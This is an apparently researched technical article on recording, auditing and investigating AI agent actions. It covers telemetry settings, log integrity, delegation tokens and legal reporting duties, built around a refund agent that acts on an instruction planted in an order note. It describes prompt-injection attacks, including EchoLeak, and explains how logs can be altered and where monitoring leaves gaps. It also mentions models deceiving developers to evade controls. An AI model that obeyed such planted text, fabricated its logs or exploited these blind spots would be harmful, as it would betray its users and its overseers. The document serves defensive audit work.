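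Engineers can set a longer wait and have the Collector end it early when the trace's root span arrives, since that span normally ends last. This takes more memory. They can also set a size limit above which the Collector immediately drops a trace, but they then risk losing their longest and most complicated runs.

Claude Code exports events separately from traces, so the shop could discard most traces and still keep every `tool_decision` event. An investigator would then know that a hook had blocked a tool call, even if the trace had been discarded.

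### The cost of keeping everything

Zhang and colleagues give 64 spans as the size of a representative run in one of their applications. If the shop has a million such runs a day and each span takes 2 kilobytes, it needs:

```
1,000,000 runs × 64 spans × 2 KB  =  128 GB a day
```

That is 3.84 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on one large disk. Keeping 1 percent would reduce the daily total to 1.28 GB.

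Full message content takes far more space because each model call repeats the earlier history. Suppose 20 of the 64 spans are model calls and each step adds 10 kilobytes of text:

```
10 KB × (1 + 2 + ... + 20)  =  2.1 MB per run
1,000,000 runs × 2.1 MB     =  2.1 TB a day
```

Measured sizes vary widely. Traces in the XPerf tests averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was 27.46 MB. At that average, a million requests would produce 4.6 TB. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured everything that agents left on disk, including saved states and debugging files. In a company's system for preparing supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB, but a tenth of tasks left at least 81 MB, so storage planned from the median would fill up quickly.

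Much of this data is repeated. *TraceLab* (2026) found that text the model had already read made up 59.5 percent of the cost of using coding agents, and new input 29.2 percent, although providers charge only about a tenth of the normal input price for repeated text. Those figures imply very roughly 20 repeated tokens for each new one. In an extreme test by Yu and colleagues, an agent checked a 2 KB status file 200 times, and the LangGraph framework left 323 MB on disk.

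Yu and colleagues then stored each block of text once and replaced the copies with references. This reduced storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, depending on the framework, and they could still reconstruct the conversations as well as before. For the shop, storing each 10 KB portion once would reduce the message text from 2.1 TB to 200 GB a day. That saves about as much space as discarding nine runs in ten, but keeps all the evidence.

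OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second and says it may be unsuitable at tens of small traces a second or fewer. A million agent runs a day is about 12 a second. Agent traces aren't small, but an operator at that volume should still remove duplicates before considering whether to discard whole runs.

### What the settings leave out

A trace kept by sampling can still lack the text an investigator needs. The investigator of the refund run had five questions: (1) what went into the model, (2) what the model produced, (3) what happened in the world, (4) which safety layer acted, and (5) on whose behalf the agent was working. The table, which follows Anthropic's documentation, starts with Claude Code's defaults and adds one setting at a time. It covers only what Claude Code exports.

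| Setting added | What the investigator gains | Questions without a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| None: telemetry is off | Nothing | All five |
| Events and traces on | Times, text lengths, permission decisions | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` | The customer's message and the model's replies | 1 (no order note), 2 (no tool arguments), 3, 5 |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` | The order number, the refund amount and the email tool's name | 1 (no order note), 2 (no outside address), 3, 5 |
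| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1` | The look-up's result, including the note | 1 (no standing instructions), 2 (no outside address), 3, 5 |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=file:<dir>` | The complete input and output of each model call, except reasoning | 3, 5 |

Question 4 can be answered once events are on, because Claude Code doesn't treat a decision or its source as content. The reason for the decision still has to come from the guardrail's own log. Changing the content settings doesn't help with question 3, because Claude Code records one successful refund call even though the payment service made two payments. To answer question 5, the shop has to record which customer each session served. If the agent signs in with an API key, Claude Code's events identify only the installation and the session.

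Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking from the exported inputs and outputs, and no setting restores it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logging methods recorded reasoning and permissions less consistently than inputs and results.

Long text may also be incomplete. With `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=1`, Claude Code puts the text in events instead of files and truncates each input or output at 60 KB by default. If every step adds 10 KB to the input, truncation begins by the seventh model call. The event records the truncation and the original length.

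According to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents*, a company that sets up its own collector for Anthropic's Microsoft Office agents receives, by default, the first 4,000 characters of each prompt, tool input and tool output, without redaction. It does not receive the model's replies. An instruction 5,000 characters into a spreadsheet's text would not appear in the record. The span does include the number of characters in the full tool output, so an investigator can tell that some text is missing.

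A missing attribute can be harder to notice than missing text. An operator can limit how many attributes each log record carries. If the limit is too low for a `tool_decision` event, OpenTelemetry's software drops `parent_agent_id` first, then `agent_id`, `request_id`, `permission_mode`, `classifier_category` and `classifier_verdict`. Claude Code normally omits both agent identifiers for the main agent's actions, so a sub-agent's action that has lost them looks like the main agent's. Without `classifier_verdict`, classifier blocks look like rule matches, as they did in older versions. An investigator should check the limit before drawing conclusions from a missing attribute.

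### The conflict with privacy

Full records of the refund run would contain the customer's messages and order, and perhaps the whole customer list. If the agent had copied the list into the email, the guardrail would have stopped the email from reaching the outside address, but the tracing software would still have copied the blocked call's arguments, including the list, into the trace store. An outside company running that store would then have the list. Commands can also contain passwords, and Claude Code exports full shell commands when tool details are on.

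The shop can reduce this risk in several ways, which differ in what they leave for an investigator.

**Redaction** replaces sensitive text with a marker. It preserves the order of events and, if it is selective, some of their meaning. For example, when Claude Code exports a company's managed settings, a rule against reading certain files becomes `Read([REDACTED])`. An investigator can tell that a rule restricted reading, but not which files it covered.

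In the refund run, a filter that replaced every email address with the same marker would destroy the best evidence that the model copied the outside address from the order note. Giving each address its own label, such as `EMAIL-1`, would preserve the match between the two. A filter can also leave a readable copy of the user's message if it covers only the older field name, because Claude Code has put the message in both `prompt` and `prompt_text` since version 2.1.287.

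**Hashing** replaces a value with its fingerprint. An investigator can check whether two records contain the same address, or whether a suspected address matches, even though the records don't store the address itself. But someone can easily recover short or predictable values by hashing guesses. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test them all in ten seconds. Anthropic leaves the hash of a company's managed settings out of its exports by default because someone could recover a short policy this way.

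Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from testing guesses, though anyone with the key still can. The shop has to use the same key in every log that an investigator may need to compare.

**Separate encrypted storage** preserves the most, because investigators with the key can still read the full text. Claude Code has an option to write inputs and outputs to separate files, leaving only a file path in each event, but the organization has to encrypt the files and control access to them. Investigators can no longer retrieve the text if the key is lost or if someone moves the files without updating the references.

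Storing duplicate text only once complicates deletion. If two customers' records share a block of text, deleting it for one customer damages the other's record. Yu and colleagues advise deleting a block only when no remaining record refers to it. They also recommend a separate store for each client company, because shared hashes can reveal that two clients hold the same text.

**Short retention** preserves everything, but only for incidents that someone discovers in time. The shop might delete message text after 30 days unless an investigator extends the period for an incident. That would work for the refund run, which two teams notice the next morning. It could fail if the agent saved the order note to memory and acted on it six weeks later, because the shop would already have deleted the text of the session in which the agent first read the note.

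The shop could sensibly keep spans and permission decisions for every run for about a year, subject to any legal limits, and encrypted message text for a shorter period. Any extension of retention should cover every trace in the conversation, any earlier session that wrote to the agent's memory, and the guardrail policy in force at the time.

It should also cover the transcripts that Claude Code saves on the agent's machine, which may contain text that the shop never exported. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but only while it is running. A machine that has been idle for six weeks may still have the old transcripts, and an investigator should copy them before starting Claude Code, which could delete them.

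## Whether the records can be trusted and whose action they show

A record that survives sampling and deletion may still be incomplete or false, and how far to trust it depends largely on which program wrote it. In the refund run, for example, the payment service's log is better evidence of how much money left the shop than the agent's log, which contains only one successful refund.

### Records from inside and outside the agent

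Most agent records come from the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. If the harness has a bug, or an attacker has compromised it, the same fault can affect both the agent's actions and the record of them. Gateways, tool servers and operating systems are separate from the harness, so the records they keep are less likely to share the fault, but those records usually contain less. A mail gateway can log the recipient of an email but not the text that led the agent to write it. An investigator needs the harness's log to explain an action and the outside log to check that explanation.

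Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They also found an ordinary failure in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, these rejections left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, and every one of those records looked complete. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

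Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records, the best of three language models noticed 49 percent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people noticed 37 percent and wrongly suspected 10 percent.

Comparing the agent's record with a second one worked much better. The researchers ran the agents in a sandbox that kept a log, outside the harness, of all traffic with the model, every program started and every file changed. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the agent's record, and entries found only in the agent's record had been fabricated or changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls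 also matched the sandbox's log exactly. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method might work less well on long runs.

An outside log covers only the points it monitors. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. Each recorder numbers its own entries, so a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering. An action that bypasses all five points is never numbered, so its absence from the log can't be detected this way.

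The service that receives a request can also provide the second record. Under the design in *Notarized Agents* (2026), the payment service would sign a receipt for each refund, so the shop would hold two receipts regardless of what its own program had logged. The design merges receipts as duplicates if they match on several details, including the time to the nearest second and the hashes of the request and reply. The shop's two refunds were three seconds apart, so the design would count them separately. If the retry had come within the same second and produced an identical reply, the design would have counted them as one. A lack of receipts doesn't establish that the agent did nothing, because it may have used services that don't issue them.

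### A hash chain with three records

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before, so an auditor can detect later changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version whose first record has the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, part of the agent's log might look like this:

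```
   content                         previous   own hash
1  refund tool called, 40.00 USD   GENESIS    a41c
2  refund tool succeeded           a41c       7be2
3  email rejected                  7be2       d905
```

The program calculates each record's hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash. Suppose someone changes record 2 to "refund tool failed". Its hash becomes, say, `19f0`, but record 3 still contains the original hash, `7be2`. A checking program that recalculates the hashes in order will report the mismatch. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3 would then follow record 1, whose hash is `a41c`.

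No later record contains the hash of record 3, so the chain doesn't protect that record. An auditor also can't tell from the chain alone whether someone has rebuilt the whole log. To check for either problem, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash stored separately from the log.

A more basic limitation is that this chain is valid even though the shop paid twice. The agent's program never recorded the second payment, so no hash depends on it. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's log and making the agent omit or invent an entry in each of 28 runs. The chain passed verification in all 28, and the outside log exposed every false record.

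Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of why this has to be so. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and consider two possible histories:

- The agent sent two emails, and a person approved both.
- The agent sent the same two emails and a third that nobody approved, and its log omits the third.

The agent's log is identical in both histories. Any method that reads only that log must give the same answer for both, so it can never correctly confirm the claim. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed logs are identical too. Disproving the claim takes only one authenticated email without an approval, provided that the log of approvals is complete.

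The shop would face the same problem if it claimed that its guardrail checks every outgoing email. To support the claim, it would have to match the guardrail's log against the log of a mail server that handles all its email.

### Signatures, anchors and Agent Flight Recorder

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed a record. If the agent's program holds the key, the signature is evidence that the program produced the record, but not that the record is true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about append-only logs, in which programs can add entries but not change old ones. If the operator also runs the log, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

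Anchoring reduces that dependence. The operator periodically gives a hash of the log to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. If anyone later changes the entries that the hash covers, they no longer match it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with anchoring. For each action, the system records the tool call the model proposed, any policy checks and human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions and which agent delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning text varies between models and because providers may forbid logging it.

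The recorder groups its records into batches, for example of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. To prove that a record belongs to a batch of 100, the shop would have to supply only seven other hashes (224 bytes), not the other 99 records. The recorder then combines the batch's final hash, M, with the result for the previous batch:

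```
R(this batch) = hash( M(this batch), R(previous batch) )
```

It writes this 32-byte result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Each result depends on the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible break.

On synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these costs:

| | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
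| Time that 99 percent of events stay under | 30.7 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The system adds about 27 microseconds to plain logging, which is negligible beside a model call. The paper's summary uses "adds" for the total time, which is about 48 microseconds. Events are slowest when the recorder closes a batch and signs the anchor.

The researchers also tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the last record each time. With the batch hashes, the system detected them all. When two versions of the log were each internally consistent, only the anchors revealed the discrepancy.

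Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These are projections from a test network, and real fees fluctuate. The cost depends on the number of anchors, at about 0.23 cents each on the cheaper network, and not on the number of events. An operator who anchored once a minute would pay:

```
1,440 anchors × $0.0023  ≈  $3.30 a day
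```

The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain enough for internal audits if it is kept on storage that prevents overwriting, and companies that agree in advance on a timestamping service may find that cheaper than a blockchain. A public blockchain is mainly useful in a dispute between companies that never agreed on a neutral party. It stores only hashes, so if the shop deletes the records, the hashes prove little more than that a log existed. The system protects only the events that reach it, and completeness is explicitly not one of its goals.

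Few agent systems seem to offer even this much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed. Standards are still at the draft stage. One draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), proposes a common format for signed records of agents' conversations and tool calls.

### Controlling where records go

An organisation must also ensure that records reach a collector it controls. In Claude Code, administrators can fix the destination through managed settings. Anthropic says that if these specify a collector, Claude Code removes any conflicting addresses a developer set and writes a warning to its debug log. Settings in a code repository can't turn telemetry on, choose its destination or start capturing message text. This matters because developers often open repositories that strangers wrote.

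Administrators who centrally set the address where Claude Code sends its records may still receive none, because separate settings control whether it exports each kind of record. Anthropic advises administrators to set those centrally too. Sessions that run in the cloud need their own configuration, because settings on employees' computers don't apply to them.

An investigator who finds no events from an old session should check which version of Claude Code it ran. Before version 2.1.217, a developer's own setting for one kind of record could send those records to a different collector, where they may still exist. From version 2.1.274, Claude Code starts each session by writing an event that lists the sources of its managed settings. Administrators can use this event to find machines with an unexpected configuration, but to find machines that send nothing, they have to compare the events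 they receive with a list of the machines that should be reporting.

### Why a trace identifier doesn't prove origin

Any program that can send a web request can put any valid trace identifier in the header, and the receiver can't tell from the identifier where it came from. If the payment service received a third refund request with the refund run's trace identifier, the sender could be the shop's agent, a test program that had inherited the identifier, or someone who had copied it from a log.

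The payment service should therefore record which API key or certificate authenticated each request, next to the trace identifier. The credential is evidence of who sent the request, although someone may have stolen it or several programs may share it.

User fields in telemetry also vary in reliability. When a developer signs in to Claude Code through an organisation's gateway, Claude Code takes the developer's identity from the sign-in and marks its telemetry records `identity.source: gateway-oidc`. It adds these values last, so custom attributes can't replace them. Events from before the sign-in carry an anonymous identifier and lack the marker.

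### When several people share an agent

A span with the agent name `refund-support` and a version number identifies a piece of software. Thousands of customers may use that software on the same day, and the name doesn't show which of them, if any, authorised a given action.

Claude Tag, an Anthropic service in public beta, is a documented example of this problem. It lets people in a Slack channel give Claude a task by tagging it. According to Anthropic, Claude works under its own accounts in channels. It posts as the Claude app, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and uses a service account (an account for a program) in every other connected tool. Anthropic therefore warns operators not to rely on the user fields in telemetry to identify who tagged Claude. Anthropic also says in its audit guidance that there is no log of every task and who asked for it.

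Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for this design. An agent may act long after the person who asked has logged off, and several people may direct it in the same thread, so it is unclear whose permissions should apply. Permissions belong to the channel instead. An employee who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has access, and the repository's log will show Claude's account, not the employee's.

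Suppose the shop's staff used Claude Tag and an unexplained refund appeared under its service account. The payment log would record the time and the account. Pull requests link back to the Slack thread that led to them, but for a payment the investigator would probably have to find the thread using the time in the payment log. On the Enterprise plan, the investigator could read the session's transcript through the interface described in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. If the refund came from a scheduled routine, the administrators' Activity page would show who had created it.

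The same page offers an export of network events, but a request can go through without appearing in it. Anthropic recommends also checking the connected service's own log. That log may name a person when Claude used someone's personal connectors, which happens in direct messages and, with the person's permission, in channels. However, pull requests from direct messages still appear under the Claude GitHub App.

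A shared account can leave it unclear whether an agent acted. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. To settle this, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

Anthropic plans to let users approve individual sensitive actions, and to add a check that the person making a request has permission, not just the channel. Investigators could find some of the missing names in records of those approvals and checks.

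### What a delegation record would add to the refund trace

A delegation record states who gave an agent authority, and for what. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs access to accounts, already supports a simple form of this record. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tokens that name the user in a `sub` field and the agent in an `act` field. Nested `act` fields can record a chain of agents, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority passed on at each step. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace that chain back to a person.

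A capability token contains the permission itself, and a service can check it without contacting the issuer. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes tokens that grow as agents delegate. Each agent adds a signed block that can narrow the permissions but never widen them, and that has to state a purpose. At the end, the agent that did the work can add a block with the result. A simplified token for the refund might look like this:

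```
block 0  authority    from the shop's application, for customer 8812
                      look up order 4471, refund up to 40.00 USD
block 1  delegation   from the refund agent to the refund tool's server
                      refund up to 40.00 USD
                      purpose: customer asked for a refund
block 2  completion   from the refund tool's server
                      refund succeeded, 40.00 USD
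```

With this token, an investigator could tell on whose behalf the agent made the refund. The customer probably has no signing key, so the evidence is the application's signed statement that it was serving customer 8812. *SentinelAgent* (2026) requires every delegation chain to start with a human user, but the shop would still depend on its application to identify that user correctly.

The token would be more useful for the email. None of its blocks permits sending email, so a mail tool that checked tokens would have refused the request, and the investigator could see that nobody had delegated the task. This works only if the permissions are narrow. If the shop had let the agent send email so that it could issue receipts, the token would have to restrict the recipients as well. *Bounded Agents* warns that a token for reading documents and sending email doesn't forbid combining the two to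 send confidential data outside.

The token would not have prevented the double refund. Prakash's amounts are ceilings, not running balances, so each 40-dollar request would have passed. The completion block would also have shown one refund, because by default it contains only the report from the agent or tool that did the work. A signature from the payment service would be better evidence. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes single-use credentials that work only after the system has reserved the amount against a limit. With such a credential, the payment service would have refused the retry.

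If the shop required an employee to approve each outside email, it would have to keep the approval somewhere other than the agent's log. In Zhao's main example, an agent logs that a user clicked "confirm", but the authorisation server has no grant for that email. The company's policy requires a grant that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash, so the click isn't enough. Another IETF draft pairs signed evidence of authorisation with a record of the request the program then sent, so an investigator could compare the two. None of these records shows what the approver understood.

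Overhead is unlikely to be an obstacle, since each block in Prakash's tokens takes 340 to 380 bytes and a service can check the whole token in under a millisecond. Adoption is harder, because a token restricts an agent only if the services that receive it check it. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found none used authentication. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model may choose which permissions to pass on. Cryptography can stop later agents from widening a grant, but it can't show that the original grant was sensible.

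The shop could connect the token to the refund trace by putting the token's hash on the `execute_tool` span. It shouldn't store the token itself there, because anyone who can read the trace might be able to use the token until it expires.

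## Who must keep records and who may inspect them

At least three organisations hold records of the refund run. Anthropic runs the model and the shop runs the agent. Suppose an outside company runs the payment service. Even if each of them logged everything it could, their answers to the investigator's five questions would differ:

| Question | Anthropic (provider) | The shop (deployer) | The payment company (tool owner) |
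|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What went into the model? | The full input of each call | The same, if it recorded message text | Nothing |
| 2. What did the model produce? | The full output, with its reasoning | Replies and tool calls | Only the requests that reached it |
| 3. What happened in the world? | Whatever the tool results reported | One successful refund, no email | Two refunds |
| 4. Which safety layer acted? | Its own classifiers | The guardrail and the permission decision | Its own fraud checks, if any |
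| 5. On whose behalf? | The shop's account | The customer | The shop's credential |

The shop has the most complete records, but only the payment company recorded the second refund, and the payment company's records contain nothing about what the model read.

If one of Anthropic's classifiers had cut off the response instead, the shop would have received little more than a stop reason, and only Anthropic could have said which check intervened. None of the parties in the table knows who wrote the order note, although the shop's order system might show which account entered it.

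An investigator at one of these companies therefore needs records from the others and a way to join the records together. Whether the others have kept their records and must hand them over depends on contracts and sometimes on law.

### Activity logs and agent identifiers

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed that both the company that serves an agent and the owners of the tools it uses should keep activity logs. The company's log is better for learning how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool owner's log is better for learning what the tool did to the world. They assume that the company can generally see all the agent's outputs, while a tool owner sees only those that concern its own service. This assumption holds for the model's tool calls, but not for the second payment request, which came from the refund tool's server.

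The paper also proposed agent identifiers, which show the other party in an interaction that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. On a payment request, the identifier could be a header. A designer has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it names a particular agent or only indicates that an agent is involved. The identifier can also point to an "agent card", which describes the agent's developer, user, tools and permissions.

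Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator that receives complaints about an agent running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to the agent's card, then asks the company serving the agent to investigate or shut it down. Similarly, if both refund requests named the shop's refund agent and order 4471, the payment company could ask the shop whether it had meant to pay twice.

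An outsider can't use a trace identifier to find out whose agent acted, because it only connects the records of one run. Thousands of runs can share an agent identifier, so it can't identify a particular run. The payment company would need both, plus some proof that the sender hadn't copied them. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods, like those that verify software, for identifiers unique to one deployed agent.

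The paper offers these measures as options to study and doesn't advocate introducing them immediately. It also acknowledges a large gap when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machine, because no outside company keeps the agent's log. Cloud companies might notice very large deployments of this kind, but one refund agent on a rented server would not stand out.

### What to report and what to keep

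In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) work out which records are needed from the causes an investigator might need to test. They distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code around the model). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

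The two halves of the refund run look quite different under this scheme:

| Kind of cause | Double refund | Attempted email |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Code that resends a payment without checking | No filter on text from order notes |
| Contextual factor | A late reply from the payment service | A planted instruction, and access to the customer list |
| Cognitive error | None | The model acts on a stranger's instruction |

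Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the harm, with the other factors behind them. This works well for the email but not for the double refund, where the model made no mistake. An investigator who insisted on filling in the last row for the refund would blame the wrong component.

They then separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks:

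| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component |
| System | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Technical documentation and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do and what access it requires | The agent's calls, the results, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

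"Every other component" includes classifiers and guardrails, so a company that followed this advice could usually name the safety layer that acted. The tool's state is just as useful. A record of the customer's balance before and after the refund call would show the surplus 40 dollars, although the shop may have to get that record from the payment company.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, which they don't specify in days, and extending it when an incident needs more investigation. They suggest longer periods where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account, or reads material about weapons. The refund agent moves money, so the shop would have reason to choose a longer period even before an incident.

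They took Anthropic's practice in 2025 as a model. Anthropic stored an organisation's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. In the refund run, the shop's own guardrail stopped the email, and Anthropic may never have flagged the conversation. If it didn't, it would presumably have deleted its copy after 30 days. Approved customers can also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. If the shop had one, its own records would be the only ones.

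### What outsiders could learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, resembles the attempted email. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The published account describes a demonstrated vulnerability, not a known theft.

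Ezell and colleagues tried to reconstruct the causes from public advisories. They could establish the route of the attack and infer that Copilot's defences had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not determine how those defences worked or which kinds of email would get past them. They also could not tell whether the model had misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or had correctly classified it as foreign and followed it anyway.

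That last uncertainty affects the choice of fix, because marking outside text more clearly might address the first problem but do nothing for the second. According to the paper, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix to decide between them. Even the reasoning might not settle the question. Still, the public record of this well-known incident contained too little information for outsiders to tell which safety layer should have stopped it, or to check that the fix was adequate.

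The same paper mentions a 2024 case in which the records were less scattered. A user gave an agent remote access to a desktop computer, and the agent made changes that left the computer unusable. Unlike most companies, the user owned the computer and had also built the program that ran the model's commands, and so could inspect both the commands and the damage.

Public incident databases depend on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they don't fill the gap. Developers have the logs but may have little incentive to publish what they find. Users can help a little when they report a problem to OpenAI, which lets them attach a conversation identifier that it can use to find the matching logs. This helps an outside investigator only if OpenAI shares what it finds.

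### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duties, but its logging rules did not yet apply at the end of 2026. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

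The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so these requirements may never apply to it. If they did, the shop would also have to check who counts as the "provider". The Act defines the provider of an AI system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A shop that built its own agent on Anthropic's model could be both provider and deployer of the agent, while Anthropic would be the provider of the model.

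*Article 12*, the logging rule in the European Commission's official online text, says high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article doesn't mention spans, tool calls or guardrails, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

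The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must at least contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Human verification is a safety layer, and this is the closest the article comes to naming one. For other high-risk systems, a company could argue that a log without guardrail decisions meets the rule. A regulator could reply that nobody can monitor a system's risks without knowing when its safeguards act. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but the text doesn't settle the question.

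Technical standards may eventually supply the detail. As of October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Vendors are already working on compliance without the rest. Naik and colleagues, for example, map OpenTelemetry traces to the Act's logging and retention articles in their own product. This shows one way to comply, but it doesn't show that the Act requires traces.

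Providers (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*) and deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*) must each keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an agent acted on a planted note six weeks after reading it, logs kept for six months would cover both events.

Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. The shop would not have to keep Anthropic's classifier records, and neither article binds the payment company just because an agent used its service. The six-month minimum also applies only to what the system logged, so any message text left out of the log would still be missing.

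### Reporting serious incidents

The Act's reporting rule, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the rule covers providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the reporting rule seems to have little to apply to before December 2027.

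Once this duty applies, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The first report may be incomplete.

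Under draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a malfunction is causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Engineers can test this by replaying a run with one thing changed. They don't have to finish the replays before reporting, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission also considers an indirect link sufficient.

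After reporting, the provider must investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that rewrote its guardrail's policy before informing them could break this rule and destroy evidence. Replaying the run on a copy looks much safer.

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement a year later. Under a voluntary Code of Practice, a serious incident report should contain the following: a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first report is due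 within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a detailed trace. A chain of events that left out a guardrail's decision would be incomplete if the guardrail had affected the outcome. But the Code binds only companies that sign it, and the list doesn't explicitly include safety layers. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that by the time a provider learns of an incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or gone. A provider that deletes message text after 30 days would have to suspend deletion as soon as it heard of a problem.

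California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, all of which a developer could provide without a distributed trace.

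| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Time | Must the record name the safety layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU logging and retention | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | At least six months | Not expressly |
| EU incident reports, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | August 2026 on paper | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not expressly |
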